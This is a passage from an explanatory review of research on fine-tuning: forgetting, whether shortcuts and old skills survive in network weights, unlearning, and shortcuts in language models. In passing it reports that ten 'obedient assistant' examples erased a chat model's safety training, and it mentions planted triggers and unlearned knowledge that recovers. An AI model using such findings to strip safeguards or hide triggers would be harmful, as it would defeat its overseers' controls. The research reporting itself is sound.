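Their result depends on fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pre-training, which was AdamW for Llama-2-7B. In the GPT-2 experiments, fine-tuning with SGD caused considerably more forgetting for the same amount of learning. So a low learning rate alone doesn't ensure the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

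Prashant and colleagues also found that LoRA gave limited protection against forgetting. On Qwen3-4B, it reached 82.3% on the new facts and lost 7.4 points on the general tests, only slightly better than standard fine-tuning. If a shortcut survives LoRA, the cause may therefore be the small size of the update rather than its low rank. Researchers would have to compare the methods at several learning rates to tell.

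### Why some models forget more

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use an approximation that separates two causes of forgetting:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

The distance is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and the curvature is how sharply the pre-training loss bends upwards in that direction. With a curvature of 3, a move of 2 units raises the loss by 6, and a move of 1 unit raises it by 1.5. The approximation works for small moves from a point where the pre-training loss has almost stopped falling.

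Longer pre-training can make a model forget more during fine-tuning, enough to outweigh what it gained from the extra training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, that its developers had saved after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) of pre-training. The later version was better before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on conversations it did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. On these tests it was roughly level with a model that had seen only 1.5 trillion tokens.

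Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each version, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the decline. But they did not find the decline in OLMo models with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. The saved versions also came from different points in the pre-training schedule, so they had different final learning rates. In a controlled experiment with models of 15 to 90 million weights, they removed this difference by lowering every model's rate to zero before fine-tuning, and longer pre-training still made the models more fragile.

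Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest features first. Let p be a feature's correct strength on the pre-training task and f its correct strength on the new task. If the network didn't learn the feature in pre-training, fine-tuning leaves its strength at zero, so it contributes p² to the pre-training loss. If the network did learn it, fine-tuning changes its strength from p to f, so it contributes (f − p)².

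For a feature with p = 0.1 and f = 0.5, these losses are 0.01 and 0.16. Learning the feature makes the network worse at the original task, because fine-tuning can then distort the feature.

Watts and colleagues tried to make models less fragile with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each training step, this method moves the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, measures the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Training then favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

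In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pre-training loss by 0.1 after sharpness-aware training and by 0.5 after ordinary training, when both versions reached the same loss on the code. An OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, was trained with the sharpness-aware method for another 50 billion. Later training on mathematics caused 31% less forgetting in this model than in one trained with the standard recipe. In the small models, higher peak learning rates in pre-training and a shorter final period of lowering the rate also reduced forgetting.

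These methods probably protect shortcuts too. Watts and colleagues measured forgetting in small models as a rise in loss on data like the pre-training data, where a shortcut still gives right answers. If a network that depends on a cue stops using it, this loss rises, which counts as forgetting. Watts and colleagues did not test how their models responded to cues, so this is an inference.

### What happens to a forgotten ability

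A network can fail at an old task even when it still has the features it needs. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, fine-tuned image classifiers on some of the classes they had already learned, using images in a new style such as sketches. In one case, accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23% to 3%, which looks like severe forgetting.

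To find out what had gone wrong, Mai and colleagues tested the features without the final layer. They averaged the features of held-out pictures from each class, then assigned every test picture to the class with the nearest average. By this measure, accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning rose after fine-tuning, so the features had improved even for those classes.

The main damage was that the network now gave higher scores to classes in the fine-tuning data than to classes absent from it. Suppose a picture of a whale scores 6 for "whale", 4 for "shark" and 7 for "dog", and only dogs were in the fine-tuning data. The network answers "dog", although it can still tell whales from sharks. Adding 2 to the score of every absent class raises "whale" to 8 and corrects the answer. A single adjustment of this kind restored much of the lost accuracy in the experiments.

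The features survived over a range of learning rates with SGD. With Adam, poorly chosen settings damaged them, but low enough learning rates and weight decay avoided this.

The same distinction appears in language models. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people at a learning rate of 0.000005, which is 1/200 of the initial pre-training rate. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

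Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model had lost the facts. They briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people, then tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half returned to 96%, even when the retraining came after the model had finished learning about the new people. The retraining contained none of the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them but lost the ability to use them in its answers.

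They saw a similar reversal in a chatbot's safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that presented it as a completely obedient assistant cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals restored the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because a model might learn to refuse harmful requests from ten examples alone.

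In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explained how this loss of access can happen. They trained a language model on two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group had its own lists of home towns, employers and other details. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from group B's lists. Recall of group A's details collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined.

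Questions about different people have much in common, so an update for one person also affects the others. In a simplified version of the model, the early shift in the internal state for an old fact is proportional to

−α × (average error signal from the new facts)

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the inputs share. At first, all the new answers push this average towards group B's lists. Every old fact shifts the same way, so the model gives wrong answers about group A, but the differences between the facts remain.

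The shift eventually makes it harder for the model to tell the new people apart. A normalization layer fixes the overall size of the internal state, so a large shift leaves less room for individual details. Further training therefore reverses part of the shift, and the model can recall the old facts again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

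They also tested OLMo 2 1B, which had learned its facts from ordinary text. When they taught it about invented people with random details, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. Recall did not recover when they taught it which companies make various real products, where the kind of product hints at the maker. But removing the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in that case too. Earlier work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, which Palit and colleagues cite, found that changing the prompt can also bring back lost abilities.

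Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, so some of the extra forgetting at high rates is reversible. Likewise, a large step might hide a shortcut without erasing it, and further training could then bring it back. These experiments were on facts, not shortcuts, but the idea fits Sha and colleagues' finding that repaired networks relearned planted triggers unusually fast.

### Why forgetting isn't aimed at shortcuts

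Fine-tuning makes networks forget some things more than others, but the evidence suggests that the forgetting does not fall mostly on shortcuts. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on two tasks, one after the other. When the model learned to answer questions without social bias and then learned school science, its accuracy on the bias task fell by 43 percentage points. When it learned science first, its science accuracy fell by only 1 point.

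The losses also varied within a task. After the model had learned to recognise toxic statements, Ung and colleagues trained it further on one of three question-answering tasks. In all three cases, it lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims. The model forgot more of the first task when the learning rate for the second was higher.

Ung and colleagues found that the model forgot a task more when training on it had ended at a point of high curvature. This correlation across a few tasks doesn't prove that curvature causes forgetting. Curvature also has no direct connection with whether a feature is a shortcut or core, and in these experiments the model mostly forgot things its developers would want to keep.

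The new data also influence what a network forgets. In Springer and colleagues' linear theory, the term (f − p)² is zero when a feature has the same proper strength in both tasks. If snow predicts ptarmigans as well in the fine-tuning pictures as it did in pre-training, fitting the new pictures doesn't require weakening the snow feature, however much other features change. Jain and colleagues likewise include recognising a spurious attribute among the pre-trained abilities a network may use to fit its fine-tuning data.

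If the fine-tuning data does not contain the cue, forgetting can weaken the shortcut only as a side effect, and developers limit such side effects when they choose settings that preserve general abilities. Researchers have measured forgetting and the survival of shortcuts mostly in different networks. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting in language models, while image networks fine-tuned at lower rates often still responded to boxes and planted triggers. The language-model experiments on forgetting did not measure reliance on a cue, so the claim that the same cautious setting would preserve both useful abilities and shortcuts in those models is an inference.

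The walking-robot experiment comes closest to measuring forgetting and shortcut survival in one system. Fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate preserved both the robot's ability to walk and its fault.

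## When the behaviour stops, is the shortcut still inside the network?

Fine-tuning can change a network's answers while leaving most of the underlying computation in place. For example, the language model that stopped recalling facts about invented people could recall them again after brief retraining on text about other people. Jain and colleagues studied this in small networks, where they could track an old skill while fine-tuning the network on a new one.

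They concluded that fine-tuning at a small learning rate rarely alters a pre-trained capability. It usually adds what they call a wrapper, a small change in a few weights or neurons that turns the result of the old computation into the new answer. Their tests support this well in small networks, but mostly show that a capability survives, which does not prove that the network still relies on it.

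### The counting experiment

The main network was a transformer (the design behind most language models) with about three million weights. It read strings of the letters a, b and c, each with a prompt naming a task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters. After pre-training on five kinds of task, the network spent 10,000 fine-tuning steps learning only to count b's.

Jain and colleagues put a shortcut into the fine-tuning data for a task that required counting b's. A chosen share of the strings had exactly one more b than a's, so a network that could already count a's could get the right answer on those strings by adding one. This gives the correct answer of 13 for a string with 12 a's and 13 b's, but it also gives 13 for a string with 12 a's and 7 b's, where the correct answer is 7. Here the old computation counts the a's, and the wrapper adds one.

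They defined a network as having a capability if a simple linear formula can read the right answer from the activity at one of its layers, for every input of the relevant kind. This definition does not depend on the network's output, so a network that never reports the number of a's can still be capable of counting them.

The learning rate peaked at 0.001 in pre-training, and the paper's appendix lists the two main fine-tuning rates as 0.00001 and 0.000001. The fine-tuning rates may therefore have been even lower than the stated tenth and hundredth of the average pre-training rate.

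If only 0.1% of the counting prompts in pre-training were about b's, the fine-tuned network generally did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. If 10% or 30% were, it learned to count b's in other strings too, even when the shortcut worked in most of the fine-tuning data. A network seems less likely to adopt a shortcut if pre-training has already taught it the core feature.

### Searching for the old skill

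Jain and colleagues first tried pruning, setting to zero the neurons they estimated interfered most with counting a's. In networks that had rarely been trained to count b's before small-rate fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons afterwards restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on the new task. They chose the neurons using examples of the old task, so the test was slightly fitted to that task. Still, deleting so few neurons could hardly have created an ability to count.

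They also trained linear probes on each of the network's six blocks. In most cases, the probes could recover the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped only at the higher of the two rates, and only in networks that had rarely been trained to count b's.

To examine attention more closely, they used a network they had compiled by having software translate a short program for counting a's directly into weights. After fine-tuning to count b's at a learning rate of 0.001, the network still attended to the a's. At 0.01, it also attended to the b's, unless the shortcut worked in every fine-tuning string.

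The compiled network is also one of the few in this field that researchers have fine-tuned with several learning rates and proportions of counterexamples. The table shows how often the network counted b's correctly in strings where the shortcut fails.

| Share of fine-tuning strings where the shortcut works | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 95.9% | 100% |
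| 80% | 0.7% | 97.0% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 39.3% | 100% |
| 100% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

In the last row, the shortcut works in every training string, and no learning rate helps. In the first column, the steps are too small for the network to learn the task in the time available, even when the shortcut never works. When the shortcut worked in half of the training strings, the low-rate network still learned it, getting 90.9% right on test strings where the shortcut held and 2.3% where it failed. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network learned to count b's from the same data.

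The highest rate also seems to have damaged the old skill. Further training at a very low rate could turn the network's attention back to the a's after fine-tuning at 0.01, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1. A compiled network has unusually sparse weights and no pre-training rate to compare with, so these particular rates are a poor guide to other networks.

### Bringing the old skill back

In reverse fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues retrained the three-million-weight networks to count a's. The control was a network that had learned to count b's but not a's. This is a fair comparison because counting either letter requires much of the same computation, which would speed up learning even in a network that had retained none of the old skill.

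Networks that had been trained to count both letters relearned the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. The control needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Networks that had rarely been trained to count b's needed about 3,000 steps, a much smaller advantage over the control. These networks were also the most likely to use the shortcut, so relearning speed gives the weakest evidence of a surviving skill in the cases most relevant to shortcuts.

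Even training the network to give wrong answers when asked to count a's did not erase its ability to count them. The ability came back about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning.

A different prompt could also reveal the old skill without any retraining. Jain and colleagues pre-trained some networks on two extra prompts for counting a's and left both out of fine-tuning. Afterwards, the networks failed to count a's when given the prompt used in fine-tuning. They counted perfectly with either extra prompt, as long as pre-training had included counting b's often enough.

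They then tried something closer to ordinary language, with models of 91 million weights that wrote children's stories. The prompts listed features that a story should have, such as a twist. The aim of fine-tuning was to stop the model from writing twists, and they prepared the data in three ways:

- Filtering left out every story with a twist.
- Randomisation did the same, but also added the request for a twist to the prompts of some stories without one.
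- Mix and match left out the twists and relabelled another feature, foreshadowing, as a twist.

They then retrained each model on stories with twists. The control's earlier training data had contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, according to a classifier with 92% accuracy.

| Fine-tuning | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
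| Filtering, higher rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomisation, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match, higher rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, lower rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match, lower rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering resembles fine-tuning on cue-free data, and it left many twists in place, especially at the lower rate. Randomisation used prompts that asked for a twist, with stories that had none. At both rates it cut twists to 12%, the same as in the control, so the removal would look complete if we tested only behaviour. But after 30 steps of retraining, these models wrote more twists than the control. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up with most of the others. The percentages fluctuate a lot, so small differences mean little.

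### A capability the network no longer uses

The compiled network shows that a model can have a capability without relying on it. After fine-tuning at 0.01 without the shortcut, it still attended to the a's, but it gave the correct number of b's for 98.8% of strings and the number of a's for almost none. When the shortcut always worked during fine-tuning, the network did depend on the a's, and it failed when the two counts no longer matched.

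The chest X-ray network that still attended to printed text after fine-tuning may be a similar case, because disabling the attention head that did this changed few of its diagnoses.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network adds three numbers, i, j and k, using three internal units:

- unit 1 = i + j
- unit 2 = i + j + k
- unit 3 = k

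The output copies unit 2 and does not depend on the other units. If the inputs are 3, 4 and 2, the units hold 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from unit 1, but setting unit 1 to zero leaves the output at 9.

This problem also arises with real shortcuts. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied the language model BERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. BERT tends to answer yes if the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The judge near the lawyer smiled", which contains "the lawyer smiled" but does not imply it.

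The study compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods designed to make the model rely less on the cue. It used a compression score to measure how easily a probe could detect the cue. The score is the number of bits needed to record which examples contain the cue without the probe, divided by the number needed with it. A higher score means the cue is easier to read from the model's activity.

On sentence pairs where the cue misleads, accuracy was 6.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.6% with the most successful method. The more accurate model still seems to have kept its representation of the cue, because its compression score was higher (4.7) than after ordinary fine-tuning (3.2). The pre-trained model scored only 1.9, so the cue became detectable mostly through fine-tuning.

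In six of the seven combinations of dataset and cue, models that relied less on the cue tended to represent it more clearly. Exceptions included two methods that improved accuracy on one dataset while making the cue harder to read. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also found that methods for reducing reliance on a cue left it in the model's activity, and concluded that they mainly change how the model connects the cue to its answers.

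A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a shortcut survives. To find out whether a network uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue in the input, as in a counterfactual test, or remove its trace from the network's activity, and then see whether the output changes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, describes experiments that removed such traces, some of which found that networks did not use the information the probes had detected.

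Pruning is better evidence than probing in this respect, because the network's own remaining layers must produce the answer from the old computation. But pruning, too, shows what the network can do after an intervention, which may differ from how it works without one.

### How long the old features last

Jain and colleagues tested networks after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed fine-tuning for much longer, up to ten million steps. They pre-trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar that offered several ways to write each symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of those ways.

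The networks soon stopped writing the missing forms, but they could still interpret them. When Luo and colleagues put a missing form into the input, the networks' internal activity was almost the same as for an allowed form with the same meaning. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

They explain the delay by how the weights move. With the Adam optimizer, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the data keep pushing the weight in one direction, it moves about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel and it moves about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

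steady push: t = D/η

random drift: t = (D/η)²

For a distance of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, this gives 1,000 steps for the steady push and a million for the drift. At a rate of 0.00001, it gives 10,000 and 100 million. Cutting the rate tenfold therefore makes the behaviour last ten times as long and the features behind it last a hundred times as long.

The measurements matched this pattern at all three learning rates tested (0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003). Pre-training had used 0.0001, so none was small in the usual sense. Luo and colleagues also removed the steady push by changing the loss to ignore forms the network had already suppressed. The features still faded on the same schedule, which supports the idea that random drift caused the fading.

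Through this drift, fine-tuning may damage a feature that never appears in its data, which cannot happen in the two-weight and product models. This could partly explain why fine-tuning on cue-free data at high learning rates removed the response to boxes and to planted triggers. But drift is not specific to shortcuts, and Luo and colleagues did not study shortcuts.

Strong weight decay made the old features disappear sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights could preserve them throughout the experiment. Neither had much effect on how quickly the behaviour stopped.

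They found a similar order of events in a model pre-trained on English and French. Within 100 steps of fine-tuning on English alone, the model nearly stopped writing French, but its internal features for French deteriorated only later. If French text returned to the training data before then, the model recovered its French immediately. In larger models that write computer code, they saw the two stages only in limited cases.

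Wrappers may also be less common when the pre-trained model has little skill to reuse. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) notes that some earlier studies used tasks the models could already do well. It found that in models that started out poor at mathematics tasks, fine-tuning created new circuits, mainly by changing the connections between components. A network that never learned to recognise birds by shape may also need more than a wrapper to do so.

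### Evidence from attempts to erase information

Unlearning methods try to remove particular information from a trained network, so they are a harder test of whether old computations survive. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a wrapper-like failure in which some neurons learn to suppress the unwanted knowledge, but the knowledge remains in the network.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested unlearning in image networks small enough that they could compare the results with the ideal baseline, a network trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. In one experiment they tried to make a network forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several methods cut accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, about the same as the baseline. They then fine-tuned both kinds of network on the other training pictures. Accuracy on the 500 pictures rose to nearly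 100% in the unlearned networks but stayed at 50% in the network that had never seen them.

The result depended on the choice of pictures. With typical aeroplanes, unlearned networks behaved much like the network trained from scratch, so the test was not very informative. The methods that best resisted recovery moved the weights far from their pre-trained values. Linear mode connectivity between the old and new networks also helped predict whether the network would recover the pictures, which fits Lubana and colleagues' findings on boxes.

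*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) gives one reason that unrelated training can restore erased information. In networks whose weights researchers can read directly, fine-tuning on unrelated material moved the weights back almost exactly along the direction of the original erasure.

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) presents a method that can quickly restore erased concepts from a few images after short-term forgetting, but works much less well after long-term forgetting.

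### What would show that a shortcut is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, for original weights θ, an unlearning method U and an answer Y,

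I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the researchers estimate it by splitting a set of unrelated facts in two. They apply unlearning to all the facts, then retrain the model on one part and test it on the other. The retraining cannot teach the model the test facts, so any that return must still have been in the weights. For facts learned in pre-training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

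*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, which corrects an error in one of the datasets, reports, however, that retraining could not recover invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Tests on recently added information may therefore make removal look easier than it is for information from pre-training.

Relearning speed is harder to interpret. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes it as a measure of how well unlearning has worked. Deeb and Roger object that it lacks a reliable baseline, because a fact that returns after some number of steps may have been hidden or may just be easy to learn. Some methods also slow down any further fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues' networks took longer to relearn the missing forms even though the features for those forms were still intact, because fine-tuning had kept making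 the forms less probable.

The best baseline for a shortcut would be a second network with the same design, pre-trained on the same pictures with their backgrounds shuffled and then fine-tuned in the same way. If the first network has lost the shortcut, changing only the background should have the same small effect on both networks. Both should also take equally long to learn the shortcut at each of several learning rates, and neither should show it after training on unrelated pictures.

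Researchers could also adapt Deeb and Roger's split. They could pre-train a network on many animals, each with its own randomly chosen background, and fine-tune it until it ignored the backgrounds. They could then retrain it on half of the pairings and test it on the rest. A network that had lost the pairings might learn to use backgrounds again, but it could match the remaining animals to their backgrounds only by chance.

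## Does the same hold for language models?

Current evidence suggests that the same is only partly true of language models. They also inherit shortcuts from pre-training, and some persist through later training. But many of the shortcuts in a finished language model come from its fine-tuning data. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a large language model at several learning rates and measures whether a natural shortcut survives.

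### Two shortcuts in text

One example is the word-overlap shortcut that Mendelson and Belinkov studied in BERT. In the shortcut's broadest form, a model answers that one sentence implies another whenever the second uses only words from the first, even in a different order. For example, it wrongly answers that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". The cue is the shared words, and the core feature is who did what to whom.

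Another shortcut is to write a likely string of words instead of the correct one. Suppose a model has to reverse the order of the words "moon the over jumped dog the". The correct answer is "the dog jumped over the moon", but the model might write "the cow jumped over the moon", because the nursery rhyme is much more common in its training text. This shortcut follows directly from pre-training, which teaches the model to predict likely words.

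In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this preference persisted in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1 improved on earlier models, but it still did better, and needed less reasoning, on likely examples and tasks than on unlikely ones. Training for reasoning had therefore weakened the effect of pre-training but not removed it. They tested a finished model, so their result does not show what part the learning rate played.

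### Where word overlap comes from

The origin of the word-overlap shortcut is less clear. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) also studied it in BERT. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs, and tested it on HANS, a set of pairs they designed so that word overlap gives the wrong answer half the time.

BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS, where guessing would give 50%, it got 0% right when the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

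The fine-tuning data alone could have caused this. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence but not the second, so a model could handle them with another shortcut based on the word "not". Three other networks, trained only on MNLI, made much the same mistakes. Mendelson and Belinkov's probes detected the cue more easily in BERT after fine-tuning than before, which also suggests that fine-tuning was largely responsible.

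McCoy and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, half of them counterexamples. BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. But when they left some kinds of sentence out of the new pairs, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. After seeing many pairs in which a passive first sentence did not imply the second, it got 0% right on pairs in which a passive first sentence did imply the second.

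This experiment shows that counterexamples can stop BERT from learning a shortcut during fine-tuning, but not that they can remove one it learned during pre-training.

### How pre-training makes some shortcuts easier to learn

Even when a shortcut comes from the fine-tuning data, pre-training can affect whether the model adopts it. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that adoption depends on how easily the model can extract the cue and the core feature, and on how many counterexamples the fine-tuning data contains.

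They measured extractability in bits, much as Mendelson and Belinkov did, so a feature that is easier to extract needs fewer bits. They then calculated

relative extractability = bits for the cue / bits for the core feature

If the cue needs 100 bits and the core feature needs 400, the ratio is 0.25, and the model should tend to use the cue. A ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract.

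To test this, they fine-tuned several language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of cues and core features. In one pair, the core feature was a verb that agreed with its subject, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the cue, so it is a counterexample.

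For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data, from 0% to 50%, at which the model solved the task almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pre-trained language model. T5 used the core feature even without counterexamples when that feature was easier to extract than the cue.

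This resembles the product model, in which features that are already strong are learned faster. Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown extractability causes the difference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar preference with reinforcement learning instead of ordinary fine-tuning.

More pre-training can shift this preference towards core features. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pre-trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on sentences where a grammatical rule and a superficial cue both predicted the label. In one task, every sentence whose main verb ended in "-ing" also contained the word "the".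 They tested the models on sentences where the rule and the cue predicted different labels.

They also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples. The table shows roughly when the models began to favour the grammatical rule.

| Words of pre-training text | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
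| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Close to 0%, with mixed results |

When the cue was absent, most models could recognise the grammatical features after little pre-training, but they needed much more text before they preferred those features to the cue. Most models ignored sentence length as a cue even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured capitalisation.

Warstadt and colleagues used small learning rates for fine-tuning in these experiments, from 0.00001 to 0.00003. The peak rate they had used to pre-train their own models was about 17 to 50 times higher. On one task, 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences were enough for the public RoBERTa to adopt the grammatical rule. So a few counterexamples can change which rule a model learns even when the learning rate is small. But the models had not used these cues to label sentences in pre-training, so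 changing the rule was probably easier than removing an established shortcut.

### Can the same pre-trained model learn different rules?

Chance differences in fine-tuning can also lead the same pre-trained model to different shortcuts. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, which differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer.

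The copies fell into two groups. Models in the same group were mostly linearly connected, while a barrier of higher loss separated models in different groups. The groups scored similarly on ordinary MNLI pairs, with averages of 84.4% for the larger group and 83.9% for the smaller group of 12 models. On pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group 9.6%. The smaller group seemed to ignore word order almost entirely. The larger group used some grammar but relied on another shortcut, treating any complete clause in the first sentence as true.

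These results support Lubana and colleagues' conjecture that a barrier between two networks indicates that they behave differently. They also show that runs with a small learning rate, here probably BERT's usual 0.00002, can still learn different rules.

More training did not reliably bring the groups together. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, some models near the boundary moved towards the better group, but models well inside either group moved further into it. The groups differed much less on this task, scoring 43.6% and 42.4% on its test of misleading pairs. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups in RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but had more pre-training.

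A post on an online forum used these findings to argue that fine-tuning the largest language models is probably path-dependent, meaning that the result depends on details such as the order of the data. BERT's pre-training stopped while the model was still improving, and its fine-tuned copies diverged from one another. Models pre-trained closer to the point where they stop improving, such as RoBERTa and T5, gave more consistent results. According to the post, large language models should behave more like BERT because they usually see their training data only once.

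The author presented this as speculation that experiments could test. It is also unclear how well the argument applies to newer models. The author suggested that models trained on more data for their size might fine-tune more consistently, and developers have since trained small models on trillions of words. In the comments, the author guessed that after enough pre-training, small learning rates might never move a model out of its region of low loss, while a large enough rate always could.

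### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment that separates the effects of pre-training, fine-tuning data and chance. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They did this three times for each combination, with different random seeds, which produced 12 models.

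They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement also found in people. For example, they asked each model what share of a budget to allocate. In a second version, they first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. A model that gives a higher answer to the second version shows anchoring, because the 74% should not affect its answer. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the human tendency.

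The table shows average scores for three of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an answer because of its wording | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Judging valid arguments by believability | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Weighing losses more than equal gains | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first two biases depend mainly on the pre-trained model, and the third on the fine-tuning data. Across all 32 biases, the pre-trained model mattered more. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pre-training, 0.028 by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 at random. They found the same order in six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fully fine-tuned, with scores of 0.096 for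 pre-training and 0.014 for fine-tuning data.

These scores show that pre-training had more influence, but 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a lot. Chance also affected individual biases. The three OLMo models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for preferring to keep things as they are. Fine-tuning was therefore somewhat path-dependent for individual biases, although the overall pattern was more stable.

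On the three measures reported for the original models, both scored close to 0 before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning failed to remove biases the models already displayed. OLMo's tendency to accept invalid but believable arguments, for example, rose from 0.00 to 0.53 during fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pre-training creates hidden biases that fine-tuning brings out. Alternatively, the pre-trained models may have answered the questions too poorly to show a bias, since they scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%.

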